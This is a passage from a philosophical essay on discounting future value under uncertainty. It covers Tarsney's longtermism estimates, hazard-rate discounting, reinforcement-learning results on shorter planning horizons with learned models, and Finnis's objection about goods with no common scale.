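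Tarsney's results shift in the same direction once he allows for uncertainty. He thinks we should assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to humanity settling the stars and, if it does, at least one in a thousand to r being a millionth or less. The combination has a probability of at least one in a million and a value of at least 47 million units, so it alone adds at least 47 units of expected value, compared with 1 unit from public health. Tarsney is uneasy that this depends so heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. He thinks longtermism survives if we simply maximize expected value, though it may require a "fanatical" willingness to act on such probabilities.

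His calculation uses precise probabilities and assumes that the research reduces the danger, but Greaves's donor doesn't know whether an act helps or harms. Suppose that, given the evidence, p could be anywhere from −2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to +2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If r is 1 in 10,000 and people settle the stars, the research would be worth between −3.3 and +3.3 units, and we couldn't tell from the evidence whether it was better or worse than public health. If r is 1 in 1,000, the range shrinks to a few ten-thousandths of a unit either way, and public health is clearly better. A high hazard makes the unknown effect too small to matter, but the donor still doesn't know whether the effect is good or bad.

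Treating r as a discount rate also requires that the choice doesn't change r, which Tarsney assumes. But much of Mogensen's case for cluelessness rests on the possibility that ordinary donations slightly change the risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the expected future lasts about 1,000 years. Permanently lowering the risk by a millionth of its value lengthens the expected future by a thousandth of a year, which is 8 million years of life in a world of 8 billion people. An equally small increase in the risk loses the same amount. These effects remain very large after discounting for that risk.

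Discounting by a hazard rate, the chance per year that an act's effects end, answers the objection where there is good evidence that the effects fade quickly and that the act doesn't change the rate. Repainting a bench is a fair example. For donations that might affect population, institutions or human survival, the evidence about how long the effects last is often as poor as the evidence about whether they are good or bad.

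### Planning short with an unreliable model

Engineers have found that an agent can sometimes get better long-run results by planning over a shorter horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can happen when a planner has learned its model from limited data. Such a planner can do better with a discount factor lower than the true one. If the model is exact, a shorter horizon saves computing time but makes the plans worse, which is how people had usually thought of short horizons.

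The reason resembles the overestimates that come from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. With a higher γ, more policies could turn out to be optimal, so the planner has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much value the planner can lose. Let X = 1/(1 − γ) for the true discount factor, and let x be the same quantity for the factor the planner uses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss is at most

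R × (X − x) + R × k × x²,

where k shrinks as the amount of data grows. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and the second is the cost of trusting a faulty model. (Strictly, k also rises a little with x, because it depends on how many policies could be optimal.)

If the true γ is 0.99, so that X is 100, and k is 0.01, planning with the true factor gives a limit of 100R, which is no guarantee. The limit is lowest at x = 1/(2k) = 50, where it is 75R, so the planner should use γ = 0.98. With four times as much data, k halves and the best x doubles to 100, the true value. The limit is loose because it ignores the structure of any particular problem, but experiments show the same pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that intermediate discount factors worked best and that the best one rose as the planner trained on more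 data. *POMRL* (2022) reports that good prior knowledge also lengthens the best horizon.

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between the best planning horizon when data are uncertain and the point at which looking further ahead stops helping a planner with perfect information. With perfect information, the profit from scheduling a battery rises as the planner looks further ahead and then levels off, so looking further still is redundant but harmless. A short horizon can therefore be enough because nothing later affects the decision, or advisable because the forecasts are bad, and only the second reason involves ignorance.

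*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values reducing its own uncertainty. In two tasks that required several observations, the agents behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9 per step (not per year), because neither looked far enough ahead for further observations to be worthwhile. At 0.99, the agent that valued information had a higher success rate, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. This matters for someone like Greaves's donor, who has good reason to investigate before acting. A planner that discounts heavily to limit the harm from a poor model may also lose its reason to improve that model.

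The method works because developers can try several discount factors, see how the resulting policies do by the true standard, and keep the best. The mathematics likewise assumes that errors come from having too few samples and shrink as more arrive. There are no samples of bednets' effects over a thousand years, so k is enormous. Under the formula, the shortest possible horizon is then best, but choosing it could still lose nearly everything the future could contain.

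A planner whose objective uses γ = 0.999 but which plans with γ = 0.99 will choose A, because A appears better by 5 to 15. Under its actual objective, A might be worse by 40. Choosing A may still be a sensible policy, as following a rule of thumb can be. But if a developer reports the range of 5 to 15 as what the evidence supports, the shorter horizon has hidden the cluelessness. A shorter horizon is a good way to handle ordinary uncertainty in loans, batteries and other decisions with a long record, but the objection isn't about ordinary uncertainty.

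### Goods with no common scale

None of these reasons bears on Finnis's main objection. Discounting multiplies a benefit's value by a factor, but Finnis denies that there is a single value to multiply. In the earlier choice between 10 units of health from a clinic and 10 units of learning from a library, the clinic's advantage ranged from −10 to +5, depending on w, the value of a unit of learning in units of health. If both benefits arrive in 100 years, an annual discount rate of 1% shrinks the range to between −3.7 and +1.8. The range still includes both negative and positive values, so the town still has no ranking.

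Discounting for time settles the choice only if someone has already limited w. If the clinic opens now and the library's benefits come in 100 years, the library's 10 units shrink to 3.7, and the clinic wins for every w up to 2. Finnis accepts no such limit, and with w at 3 the library wins again. A hazard makes the library's benefits less likely, and a short planning horizon leaves them out of the calculation, but neither determines how much health a unit of learning equals.
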